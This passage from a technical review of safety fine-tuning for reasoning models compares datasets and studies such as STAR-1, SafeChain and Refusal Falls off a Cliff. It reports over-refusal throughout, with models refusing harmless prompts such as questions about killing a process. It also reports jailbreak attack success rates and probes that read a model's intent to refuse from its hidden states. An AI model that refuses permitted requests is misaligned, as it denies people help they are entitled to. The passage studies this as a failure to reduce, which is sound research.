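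This much over-refusal can therefore occur without a refusal check. The check may not have changed the RealSafe-R1 data much, since R1 was instructed to refuse and the prompts were chosen to be clearly harmful.

### Adding benign examples

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal in models trained on STAR-1 by adding benign examples. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure, and R1 to write a reasoning trace and an answer for each harmless request.

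GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, for clear and relevant reasoning, and for compliance, meaning how fully it answered the question. Wang and colleagues kept the 915 examples that got full marks on all three. The compliance score catches needless refusals, which SafeChain's filter could let through.

Two student models were retrained on STAR-1 with 100, 500 or all 915 of the benign examples added. Judging by the reported averages, these were the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. The non-refusal score on XSTest rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

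In relative terms, over-refusal fell by about 30%, but harmful responses rose by about 60%, from 6.0% to 9.7%. Wang and colleagues call this loss of safety modest. Both changes exceed two standard errors, even if the two students' answers to each prompt count as one result. The trade could be worthwhile for a service that receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, an increase small enough to be chance.

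This experiment doesn't show whether filtering the benign examples helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't train another student on all 1,000 variants. Even if they had, the filter rejected only 85, so the difference would probably have been too small to detect.

The experiment also increased the amount of training. With the usual five passes, 1,915 examples take about 75 weight updates instead of 40. A control run with 915 more harmful examples in place of the benign ones would have shown whether the benign content was responsible, although more refusals would be unlikely to have the same effect.

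Zhang and colleagues report a much larger benefit from far fewer examples. They trained the 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 safety examples, with and without 100 benign ones, for each of three kinds of trace: R1's traces with the improved instruction, GPT-4o's short traces and GPT-4o's template traces.

| 7-billion-parameter student | Without benign examples | With 100 benign examples |
|---|---|---|
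| Over-refusal | up to 54.7% | 6.7% to 12.0% |
| Attack success, average of three tests | 1.3% to 2.0% | 4.0% to 7.3% |

Reasoning ability stayed close to the original student's in both cases. The rise in attack success is based on few unsafe responses, but it appears for all three kinds of trace. Each average covers 150 attempts, so the students trained without benign examples gave seven or eight unsafe responses in 450 attempts, and those trained with benign examples gave 27.

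The students trained with the improved instruction over-refused less than the others, but this may have little to do with the quality of their refusals. Their training sets all included the 100 benign examples, while STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 had none.

So few examples may matter partly because they are long. R1's answers to the benign prompts averaged 1,428 tokens including their traces, compared with 397 for the harmful prompts under the improved instruction. The 100 benign examples are 9% of that training set but contain about 26% of its tokens, so they probably had more influence than 100 examples of average length would have had.

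However, the test was unusually favourable, because the benign training prompts also came from XSTest. No prompt appeared in both training and testing, but XSTest has 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, such as harmless uses of violent words, so a random 100 would include about ten of each type. The student could learn that questions about "killing" a computer process are harmless and do well on similar test questions without getting better at judging other sensitive requests.

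*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), avoids this overlap. The team drew both harmful and benign prompts from SafeChain and used XSTest only to measure over-refusal. Each trace began with the first sentence of R1's own reasoning, followed by a sentence from GPT-4o on whether the request was harmful. For harmful requests, the trace ended with a refusal to consider the request further. For benign ones, it continued with the rest of R1's reasoning and its answer.

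In et al. trained on about 900 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, and reported much safer responses with little loss of reasoning ability. That result doesn't show how much the benign examples contributed, because the training also changed the structure of the reasoning traces.

The right number of benign examples probably depends on the dataset. Students trained on STAR-1 with its benign variants still scored only 78.1% on non-refusal. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both found that benign examples made students somewhat less safe, so builders should probably try several amounts and measure safety each time.

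### Which benign examples to keep

Evidence from ordinary chat models suggests that the choice of benign examples matters more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal as a response to "refusal triggers", features of the harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing. The model might then refuse a question about killing weeds because many of the harmful prompts mentioned killing.

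The study extracted such triggers from the harmful training data and turned them into 248 benign examples. It compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The models trained with Alpaca refused many more harmless requests, although they were trained on almost 90 times as many benign examples. The trigger-based examples also gave a better balance between over-refusal and safety.

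Wang and colleagues' variants follow a similar principle, since each is a harmless version of a harmful training request. But the researchers didn't compare these variants with an equal number of unrelated harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much matching harmless prompts to harmful ones helps a reasoning model.

After choosing the prompts, a builder can use a compliance check to remove needless refusals from the responses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a lenient check for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. It samples four responses to each prompt from the model being trained, keeps the prompt if at least one response isn't a refusal, and uses one such response as the training example.

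This check kept 91% of the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model, which refused in 17.5% of its responses on average. If all prompts had been equally likely to get a refusal, more than 99.9% would have passed, because four refusals in a row would have been very rare. The model must therefore have refused some prompts almost every time.

The 9% of prompts that failed the check produced about half of all the refusals. These were the prompts on which the model most needed training, but the check removed them because the model had given no helpful answer to train on. The simplest remedy would be to generate answers with another model. SafeChain's five-of-five rule has the same problem, because it discards the harmful prompts that are difficult for the teacher.

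*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selected prompts in nearly the opposite way. One language model wrote prompts that sounded harmful, another judged whether they were, and a pool of models tried to answer them. A prompt entered the dataset only if at least one model refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. The training set has about 15,000 of these prompts.

R1 wrote the traces and answers for the version for reasoning models. It was a sensible choice because it complied with 87.5% of the prompts in FalseReject's test set, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. Its instructions were to separate the safe and unsafe interpretations of a request, answer the safe one in detail and explain any concerns about the other.

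FalseReject reports that its data reduced refusals in ordinary chat models and made reasoning models safer. The safety gain makes sense because many open reasoning models already refused few harmless requests, and R1's answers showed them how to recognise risk without refusing outright. Both results come from the whole dataset, so they don't isolate the effect of keeping only prompts that some model had refused.

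### Refusal sentences and explanations

The wording of a refusal may also affect how widely a model applies it. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides refusals into a statement, which is a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request.

They fine-tuned four base models, which had no previous instruction or safety training, on 1,024 general instructions from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests. A larger model rewrote the responses to the harmful requests so that they contained only the statement, only the rationale, or the statement followed by the rationale. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered properly, counting partial refusals and evasive answers as failures.

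| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 49 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 44 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 | 37 | 65 |

Removing the statement and keeping only the rationale increased proper answers by 24 to 32 points compared with the full refusal. On a second set of harmless prompts, rationales alone ranked first for all four models, and the full ranking was the same for three of them.

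Safety was similar with and without the refusal statement. No version complied with more than 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of plain harmful requests, removing the statement raised compliance from 2% to 6% for the Llama model and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, but by at most one point for the other two models. When GPT-5.1 graded the same responses, the differences were no more than three points and had no consistent direction. Models trained on rationales alone were about as safe as those trained on full refusals on four tougher tests that include jailbreaks.

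Several controls make the result more convincing. Because statements are short, Kim and Kim cut the rationales to one sentence of about the same length, and the shortened rationales still had a large advantage over statements. The advantage also held in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and when they increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048.

Refusal sentences seem to cause the most over-refusal when they come first. With the Llama model, moving the refusal from the beginning to the end of the response raised the share of safe prompts answered properly from 39% to 60%. Starting every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" had a similar effect to starting with a refusal, lowering that share from 71% to 44%.

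The greeting appeared only in responses to harmful requests, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a prompt sounded dangerous, then continue with a warning. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings helped the Llama model, which reached 55%, but made little difference to Gemma, so varying the wording alone is evidently not a reliable fix.

Over-refusal was lower with specific rationales than with vague ones. The Llama model properly answered 80% of the safe prompts when the rationales named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". Compliance with harmful requests was also one to three points higher with the specific rationales. A filter could select for specific rationales, and STAR-1's relevancy score may already partly do so, because it is higher for traces that apply the right rule to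 the request.

The 1,024 Alpaca examples didn't prevent over-refusal, even though they outnumbered the safety examples by four to one. This agrees with *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which found that general instructions are a poor substitute for harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

Kim and Kim did not test reasoning models. Putting "Let's think step by step" before the test prompts didn't close the gap, but that is very different from training a model on full traces. The effect could be weaker in a reasoning model, because the refusal sentence comes after the trace instead of at the start of the output. R1's traces also tend to open the same way ("Okay, so the user…") whether or not the request is harmful, so the opening gives the student little to associate with refusal.

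Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence that stock refusals needn't cause much over-refusal in a reasoning model. They trained student models on harmful requests, each followed by an empty reasoning trace and the same refusal sentence, plus the usual 100 benign examples. Qwen3-14B then refused 4.0% of harmless requests, compared with 10.7% after training on R1's traces with the improved instruction. It also resisted attacks better, although its programming accuracy collapsed. However, the benign examples from XSTest may have hidden any over-refusal caused by the stock sentence.

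A team could test the effect of explicit refusals directly by generating R1's responses to one set of harmful prompts, then training one student model on them unchanged and another on the same responses with the refusal sentence cut from each answer. Until someone runs this test, builders have little reason to require an explicit refusal in responses that a safety classifier has already passed, and some reason to worry that the requirement favours formulaic answers.

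OpenAI has moved away from strict refusals in its reasoning models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalises unsafe output according to severity and rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, including through partial answers and safer alternatives. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, this approach made models more helpful and improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The results don't isolate the effect of filtering, because the method combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but they show that a reasoning model can be trained to handle risky requests safely without explicitly refusing all of them.

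## Choosing examples by the failures of the model being trained

A well-reasoned refusal teaches a student little if the student would have refused anyway. Filtering with judges or deduplication misses this because it uses only the examples, and SafeChain's five-of-five rule even favours prompts that are easy to answer safely. A builder can instead run the student on every prompt, then choose the examples that address its failures.

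*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (October 2025) chooses examples by measuring the student's internal activity while it reasons. It reports that training on 700 examples chosen this way made two R1 students nearly as safe as training on the full pool of 40,000.

### How a probe reads a refusal score

At each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

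$$r_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b).$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The team calls this value the refusal score, where 1 means the model seems certain to refuse.

The probe learned its weights from harmful AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and harmless requests with helpful answers from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. It was trained to tell the two groups apart using the model's hidden state at the last token before each answer. It classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

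They then applied the probe to every token of the model's traces. On many harmful prompts, the score stayed high through most of the trace, comparable to the scores of safer models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The team calls this drop the refusal cliff, and it did not occur on harmless prompts.

They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that is suppressed at the last moment. But every refusal in the probe's training data followed a harmful request, and every helpful answer followed a harmless one. A high score in the middle of a trace might therefore mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. At the end of the trace, the probe must detect something besides harmfulness, since the score falls there although the request hasn't changed.

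Other studies suggest that models often settle on compliance much earlier. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether the final response would be safe. The probe worked well even on early parts of the trace, and better than any method that relied on the text.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied prompts that the 8-billion-parameter R1 student sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The first sentence of the trace often determined which it did. On one request about identity theft, the student consistently complied when the trace began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" and refused when it began "someone is asking me how to". If the outcome is fixed that early, a high refusal score later in a compliant trace is hard to describe as an intention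 to refuse. The drop in that score could still be useful for choosing training examples.

### Ranking examples by the drop

The selection score, which the paper calls the misalignment score, is

$$\mathrm{MS}(x) = I(x) - I'(x),$$

where *I* is the highest refusal score in the student's trace for prompt *x*, and *I′* is the score just before the answer. Selecting examples takes four steps:

1. The student writes a trace for every prompt in the pool.
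2. The probe scores each token of each trace.
3. The team subtracts the final score from the highest one.
4. They sort the pool by the result, keep the top 700 examples and fine-tune the student on them.

These invented scores show which failures the method favours:

| Student's behaviour | Highest score | Final score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm and refuses | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
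| Recognises the harm, then complies | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Never recognises the harm, and complies | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The method picks out the prompt in the middle row and nearly ignores the one in the last row, although the student answered both. This makes sense if the aim is to train the student to act on harm it already recognises. But jailbreaks that hide the harm completely would produce a small drop, and the student may need training on them even more.

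The score also depends on which trace the student happens to generate. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and found that some prompts led to refusal after one trace and compliance after another. Measured on a single trace, such a prompt could show a large drop or almost none. Averaging over several traces would help, but would multiply the compute needed.

The score also doesn't measure the quality of the response the student will learn from. A prompt with a large drop could be paired with a poor refusal, so the method can't replace a check on the responses.

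### Four training sets from one pool

The pool was 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The team fine-tuned the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 students on the full pool and on three subsets, one selected by keyword matching, one by Llama-Guard and one by the probe. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training set | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
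|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full pool | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Probe | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The probe kept 1.75% of the pool, which the paper also reports as 1.7% and as a 98.3% reduction.

Averaged over the four columns, attack success fell from 30.1% to 1.6% with the full pool and to 5.0% with the 700 examples the probe selected. The 700 examples therefore produced 88% of the full pool's improvement but left about three times as many harmful responses. The JailbreakBench gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter student's gap on WildJailbreak, 6.0% against 1.0%, is probably real, because it would be about three standard errors if the test had 250 prompts, as in the SafeChain and STAR-1 tests.

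The paper's claim that the probe "substantially outperforms" the other filters is true only of the number of examples. Among the students trained on the three filtered sets, the probe's had the highest attack success in three of the four columns. The comparison also includes only one set size per filter, so a random 700 of Llama-Guard's 5,616 examples might have done as well as the probe's 700.

It is unclear what the two simpler filters selected. The paper says they identify "unsafe cases", which could mean prompts that the student answered unsafely. If so, they too would choose examples by the student's failures. But the set sizes are the same for both students, and the two are unlikely to have failed on exactly the same number of prompts. The team may instead have applied the filters to the text already in the pool, or used one student's failures to choose examples for both.

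The next table gives accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The number of weight updates is calculated from the paper's stated recipe of one pass over the training data with an effective batch size of four.

| Training set | Weight updates | MMLU-Pro, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 7B | ARC-Challenge, 8B | ARC-Challenge, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
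| None | 0 | 42.7 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| Full pool | 10,000 | 40.7 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 39.9 |
| Keyword rules | about 5,390 | 40.8 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| Llama-Guard | 1,404 | 40.8 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Probe | 175 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 41.2 |

Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with the full pool and by 0.4 with the probe's selection. Shorter training alone could explain the smaller drop, since 175 updates change a model much less than 10,000. These tests may also be a poor measure of long reasoning. Scores near 41% on four-option school science questions are surprisingly low for models that can solve competition mathematics, so the team may have run the tests in a way that made little use of the reasoning trace.

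The paper mentions shorter training as a benefit but doesn't report training times. Based on the number of updates, training on the examples selected by the probe should take about 1/57 as long as training on the full pool, if the examples are of similar length.

### Two missing measurements

The team didn't train a student on 700 randomly chosen examples, so the experiment can't show that the probe chooses better than chance. This gap is serious because small random samples did well in the SafeChain and ReSA results.

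The advantage of careful selection can also shrink quickly as a sample grows. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared random safety examples with refusals spread evenly across types of harm. With 150 examples, attack success was 27.4% for the random sample and 20.4% for the balanced refusals. With 500, the rates were 8.7% and 7.8%, a gap about as large as the error margin on each figure. If the same holds for the WildJailbreak pool, 700 random examples could work nearly as well as the probe's selection.

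Results on general instruction data are another reason to be cautious about data selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested a range of methods for choosing 10,000 examples, and none consistently beat random sampling by more than 1%. Most scores fell within the range of scores from five random samples.

Over-refusal is also unmeasured. Neither multiple-choice test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results don't show whether the student learned to recognise harmful requests or became more cautious in general.

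There is some reason to suspect the latter. The drop doesn't occur on harmless prompts, so ranking by it would remove nearly all the harmless examples from a mixed pool. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trains with reinforcement learning, collects prompts by attacking the student to find where it is vulnerable. It also adds harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, because training on harmful prompts alone led the student to refuse harmless ones.

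### Hard and easy prompts with the same refusal

*DataRx* provides better evidence that a student's failures are useful for choosing data, although it tested ordinary chat models. In one experiment, the team ran each model on harmful prompts from the Aegis dataset and separated the prompts it refused from those it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so response quality couldn't differ between the two groups. All three models were safer after training on the prompts they had failed.

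The full method replaces this yes-or-no split with a score. It first measures how strongly each response resembles a refusal in the model's hidden states, by comparing it with the average of 100 known refusals and the average of 100 harmful answers. It then subtracts the value for the model's own response from the value for the dataset's response to the same prompt. The score is high when the dataset's response is a clear refusal and the model's isn't.

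To test whether the model's own response adds anything, the team also ranked examples by the dataset's response alone and chose the top 100 from each ranking. Including the model's response in the ranking lowered average attack success for all three models and both datasets, from 3.4% to 0.7% in one case and from 45.4% to 40.2% in another.

The comparison with random examples doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method, because the method selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas the random sample could include other kinds of response, some of them harmful. A fairer control is a category-balanced random sample of refusals, which the team also tested. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

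| Model and safety dataset | Random examples | Balanced refusals | *DataRx* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, BeaverTails | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3, Aegis | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Aegis | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Aegis | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

On BeaverTails, balanced refusals account for roughly two thirds of the method's advantage over random examples. Choosing examples by the model's weaknesses adds another 9 to 14 points on BeaverTails, but only 1 to 3 on Aegis. A builder with a clean pool may therefore get most of the benefit from a simple refusal check and random selection.

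The team did measure over-refusal, using XSTest, in models that were also learning school arithmetic. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

### Scoring the whole pool

The student must generate 40,000 traces to find 700 examples, or about 57 traces for each one kept. Nearly all the compute goes to generating these traces rather than running the probe. SafeChain's responses averaged about 1,030 tokens, so 40,000 traces of similar length would contain about 41 million tokens.

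Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as generation. If the training examples are as long as the student's traces, scoring the pool and then training on 700 examples would take about 65% less computation than training on the whole pool, a much smaller saving than the 98% reduction in examples. If the training examples were only a third as long as the traces, this would save no computation.

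*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which common selection methods did worse than random selection once the researchers counted the compute used for selecting. But when choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more, the paper's own method beat random selection by two points on average while using less compute.

A builder could save much more by using the probe before generating the teacher's responses. The drop depends only on the prompt and the student's own trace, so the builder could score the prompts first, then have a large teacher such as R1 generate 700 responses instead of 40,000. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* started from a finished dataset and didn't test this.

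### Using one student's selection for another

Examples selected by one student's failures may suit only that student, whereas a judge's scores can be reused for any student. The probe can't be transferred directly between the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 students because their hidden states have different lengths, so each student needs its own. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

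The list of selected prompts might transfer better. Yamaguchi and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter student continue from opening sentences in the 8-billion-parameter student's traces. The same openings led to broadly similar outcomes, perhaps because both students had learned from R1. The two students therefore plausibly fail on many of the same prompts too, but this result isn't evidence about students with a different teacher. A direct test would train each student, in separate runs, on its own 700 examples, the other student's 700 and a random 700.

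Even for one student, a selection can go out of date, because training changes which prompts it fails. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this for tool-using models by selecting new examples each round. It collects the current model's failures, has the same model propose corrections, removes those that are unsafe, invalid or too cautious, and trains on the rest. Doing this for a reasoning model would require generating a new set of traces every round.

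## Which traces preserve reasoning ability

Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning ability, so a builder might want to keep only the examples that do little damage to it. A filter could plausibly select examples that contain a reasoning trace, or examples whose trace resembles what the student model would have written. The evidence for the first criterion is much stronger.

### SafeChain against short answers

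Jiang and colleagues trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 students on SafeChain, and separately on the same 40,000 prompts with short GPT-3.5 answers without reasoning traces. The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | R1-7B before | Short answers | SafeChain | R1-8B before | Short answers | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe responses | 36.4 | 95.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 98.1 | 62.3 |
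| WildJailbreak, safe responses | 49.6 | 96.8 | 61.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |

The short answers made both students far safer than SafeChain did, but they cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. A fall from 39.3% to 14.5% would be more than five standard errors, even with only 166 problems. R1-8B also lost 16.6 points on MATH-500.

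The gains on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, are harder to interpret. Both training sets raised R1-7B's HumanEval score from 39.0% to more than 62%, but Wang and colleagues measured the same model at 73.8% before any safety training. Jiang and colleagues' test therefore probably understated R1-7B's initial ability, and the apparent gain may have little to do with programming skill.

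This comparison changes both the teacher and the trace. Jiang and colleagues credit GPT-3.5's strict moderation for the high safety rates, but the lack of reasoning traces may be enough to explain them, since R1-7B was already 99.7% safe on StrongREJECT when forced to answer without reasoning. More than half of the 40,000 prompts were harmless, so the students also learned to answer ordinary questions without reasoning. If they stopped reasoning in general, that would explain both the safety gain and the losses on hard problems.

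### The "safety tax"

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that fine-tuning on SafeChain also reduces reasoning ability. They worked mainly with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 plain harmful prompts from SafeChain and, separately for comparison, on 1,000 examples from their own DirectRefusal dataset, in which every refusal follows the same short, fixed trace. They measured the harmful-response rate on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

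| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 with DirectRefusal, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. DirectRefusal uses the same trace in every example, so it can't teach the model to think about the request.

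The loss of reasoning ability after fine-tuning on SafeChain conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the dataset preserves reasoning. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues used only SafeChain's harmful prompts, leaving out the harmless half, where the student practises giving full answers.

Some of the "tax" may also come from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, rather than from the data. Huang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵. In their study of hesitant traces, Zhang and colleagues varied the rate for the 7-billion-parameter R1 student and found that a rate a tenth as high worked best. Higher rates clearly damaged reasoning and also made the student less safe. The best rate for a 32-billion-parameter model could be different.

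### Removing traces from the refusals

Two other studies kept the traces in the harmless examples and left them out of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave each harmful prompt an empty trace and a stock refusal. Lee and colleagues removed the traces from refusals that the students had written themselves. The table gives average reasoning accuracy. The two studies used different tests, so results are comparable only within a row. For Zhang and colleagues' students, "with traces" means R1's traces under the improved instruction.

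| Student | Study | Before | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 58.4 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| R1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 47.2 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Zhang and colleagues | 80.0 | 76.6 | 66.8 |
| R1-32B | Zhang and colleagues | 73.5 | 73.4 | 54.4 |
| R1-8B | Lee and colleagues | 67.7 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Lee and colleagues | 45.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 |
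| Qwen3-4B | Lee and colleagues | 74.5 | 77.2 | 57.8 |

Three of the seven students lost 13 to 19 points compared with their original scores, and the losses were uneven across benchmarks. Qwen3-14B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its AIME score didn't change. R1-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but improved slightly on LiveCodeBench.

Lee and colleagues suggest that training this way destabilises a student's reasoning because the student has to switch between thinking about harmless prompts and not thinking about harmful ones. A student that sometimes switched the wrong way and skipped its trace on one type of problem might show such uneven losses. But their experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, and switching can't be the whole explanation, because performance on hard problems also collapsed with SafeChain's prompts and short answers, which involved no switching.

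Removing traces usually made the students less safe too. Training on refusals without traces did not make R1-7B safer in either study. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its average attack success rate was 63.3% before training, 63.3% after training without traces and 6.7% after training with them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its safety average (lower is better) was 43.7% before training, 44.4% after training without traces and 29.5% after training with them.

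Wang and colleagues' trace-free version of STAR-1 made the same student safer, but not as safe as the full version did. That dataset had no harmless examples with traces, so the student may have learned to skip its reasoning on every prompt, and skipping reasoning alone makes R1-7B safer. The benefit of traces was smaller for R1-8B, whose safety rate was 94.6% with them and 89.5% without.

There are exceptions. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without traces, as its safety average fell from 29.6% to 27.0% (lower is safer). Qwen3-14B had an attack success rate of 1.3% after training on empty traces, the lowest of any version of that model Zhang and colleagues tested.

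Ordinary chat models, which don't write traces by default, were safer when Wang and colleagues trained them on STAR-1 without traces:

| Chat model | Before | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Wang and colleagues think the unfamiliar reasoning style may disrupt what these models had already learned about safety. These figures measure only safety, so the chat models trained without traces could also have become more prone to refusing everything. But the pattern suggests training examples should match the format of the student's normal output.

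For a reasoning model, it makes sense to discard examples whose traces are missing, empty or all the same. This check requires no model and almost no computing. The traces needn't be long, since Zhang and colleagues' student models lost little reasoning accuracy when trained on GPT-4o's short ones.

### Why a student's own responses change it least

If format matters, the wording and style of the reasoning may matter too. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility because training on SafeChain lowered the 32-billion-parameter R1 student's GPQA score by only 1.0 point, compared with 7.1 for s1.1-32B and 8.1 for a third model. Another R1 student generated SafeChain's traces, so they probably resembled this student's own reasoning more closely. But with 198 questions, all three drops are smaller than two standard errors, and the R1 student's safety also improved less than s1.1-32B's.

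Lee and colleagues make the idea precise using KL divergence, the distance between distributions that they also used to analyse filtering. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the student gives response *y* to a prompt, and *r*(*y*) the probability of that response in the training data. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y) \ln \frac{r(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence is large when the data often contain responses that the student would rarely give. Now suppose that a filter accepts only safe responses, and that the student's responses pass with probability *a*. Write *p*⁺ for the student's own distribution after filtering, with the rejected responses removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. On accepted responses, *p* equals *a* times *p*⁺. Substituting this into the formula gives

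$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln a + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The first term is the same for every dataset that passes the filter. The second term is zero if the data follow the student's own filtered distribution and positive otherwise. So among all distributions of accepted responses, the student's own filtered distribution is closest to the original model.

Here is an invented example with three possible responses:

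| Response | Student | Student, filtered | Teacher, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 50% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Refusal with an explanation | 30% | 37.5% | 80% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the student | 0 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Both filtered datasets are completely safe, but the teacher's dataset also shifts the student towards a different style of refusal. That shift accounts for 0.38 of the teacher dataset's 0.60.

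Lee and colleagues prove that filtering can't change any average score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, by more than the share of responses it rejects. For Qwen3-8B, the filter rejected 0.74% of responses to harmless prompts, so the accepted responses can be at most 0.74 percentage points less accurate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, the limit is 11 points. The theorem is about training data, so conclusions about reasoning ability need further assumptions. The limits don't cover errors introduced by the fine-tuning itself or other kinds of prompts, such as competition mathematics.

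The theorem also doesn't fully cover the data that Lee and colleagues used. For harmful prompts, they told the student to refuse, which changes how often it gives each safe response. A second theorem covers this case and shows that their data are closer to the student than a teacher's data, on average, only if the teacher's extra divergence exceeds the divergence that the instruction adds.

Staying close to the original model isn't always desirable, either. The five-of-five test on Qwen3-8B suggested that training on responses too close to a student's existing behaviour may not improve its safety at all.

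### Perplexity as a rough measure

KL divergence is hard to compute for long responses, because a student could write an astronomical number of them. Perplexity is much easier. It measures how surprising a given text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

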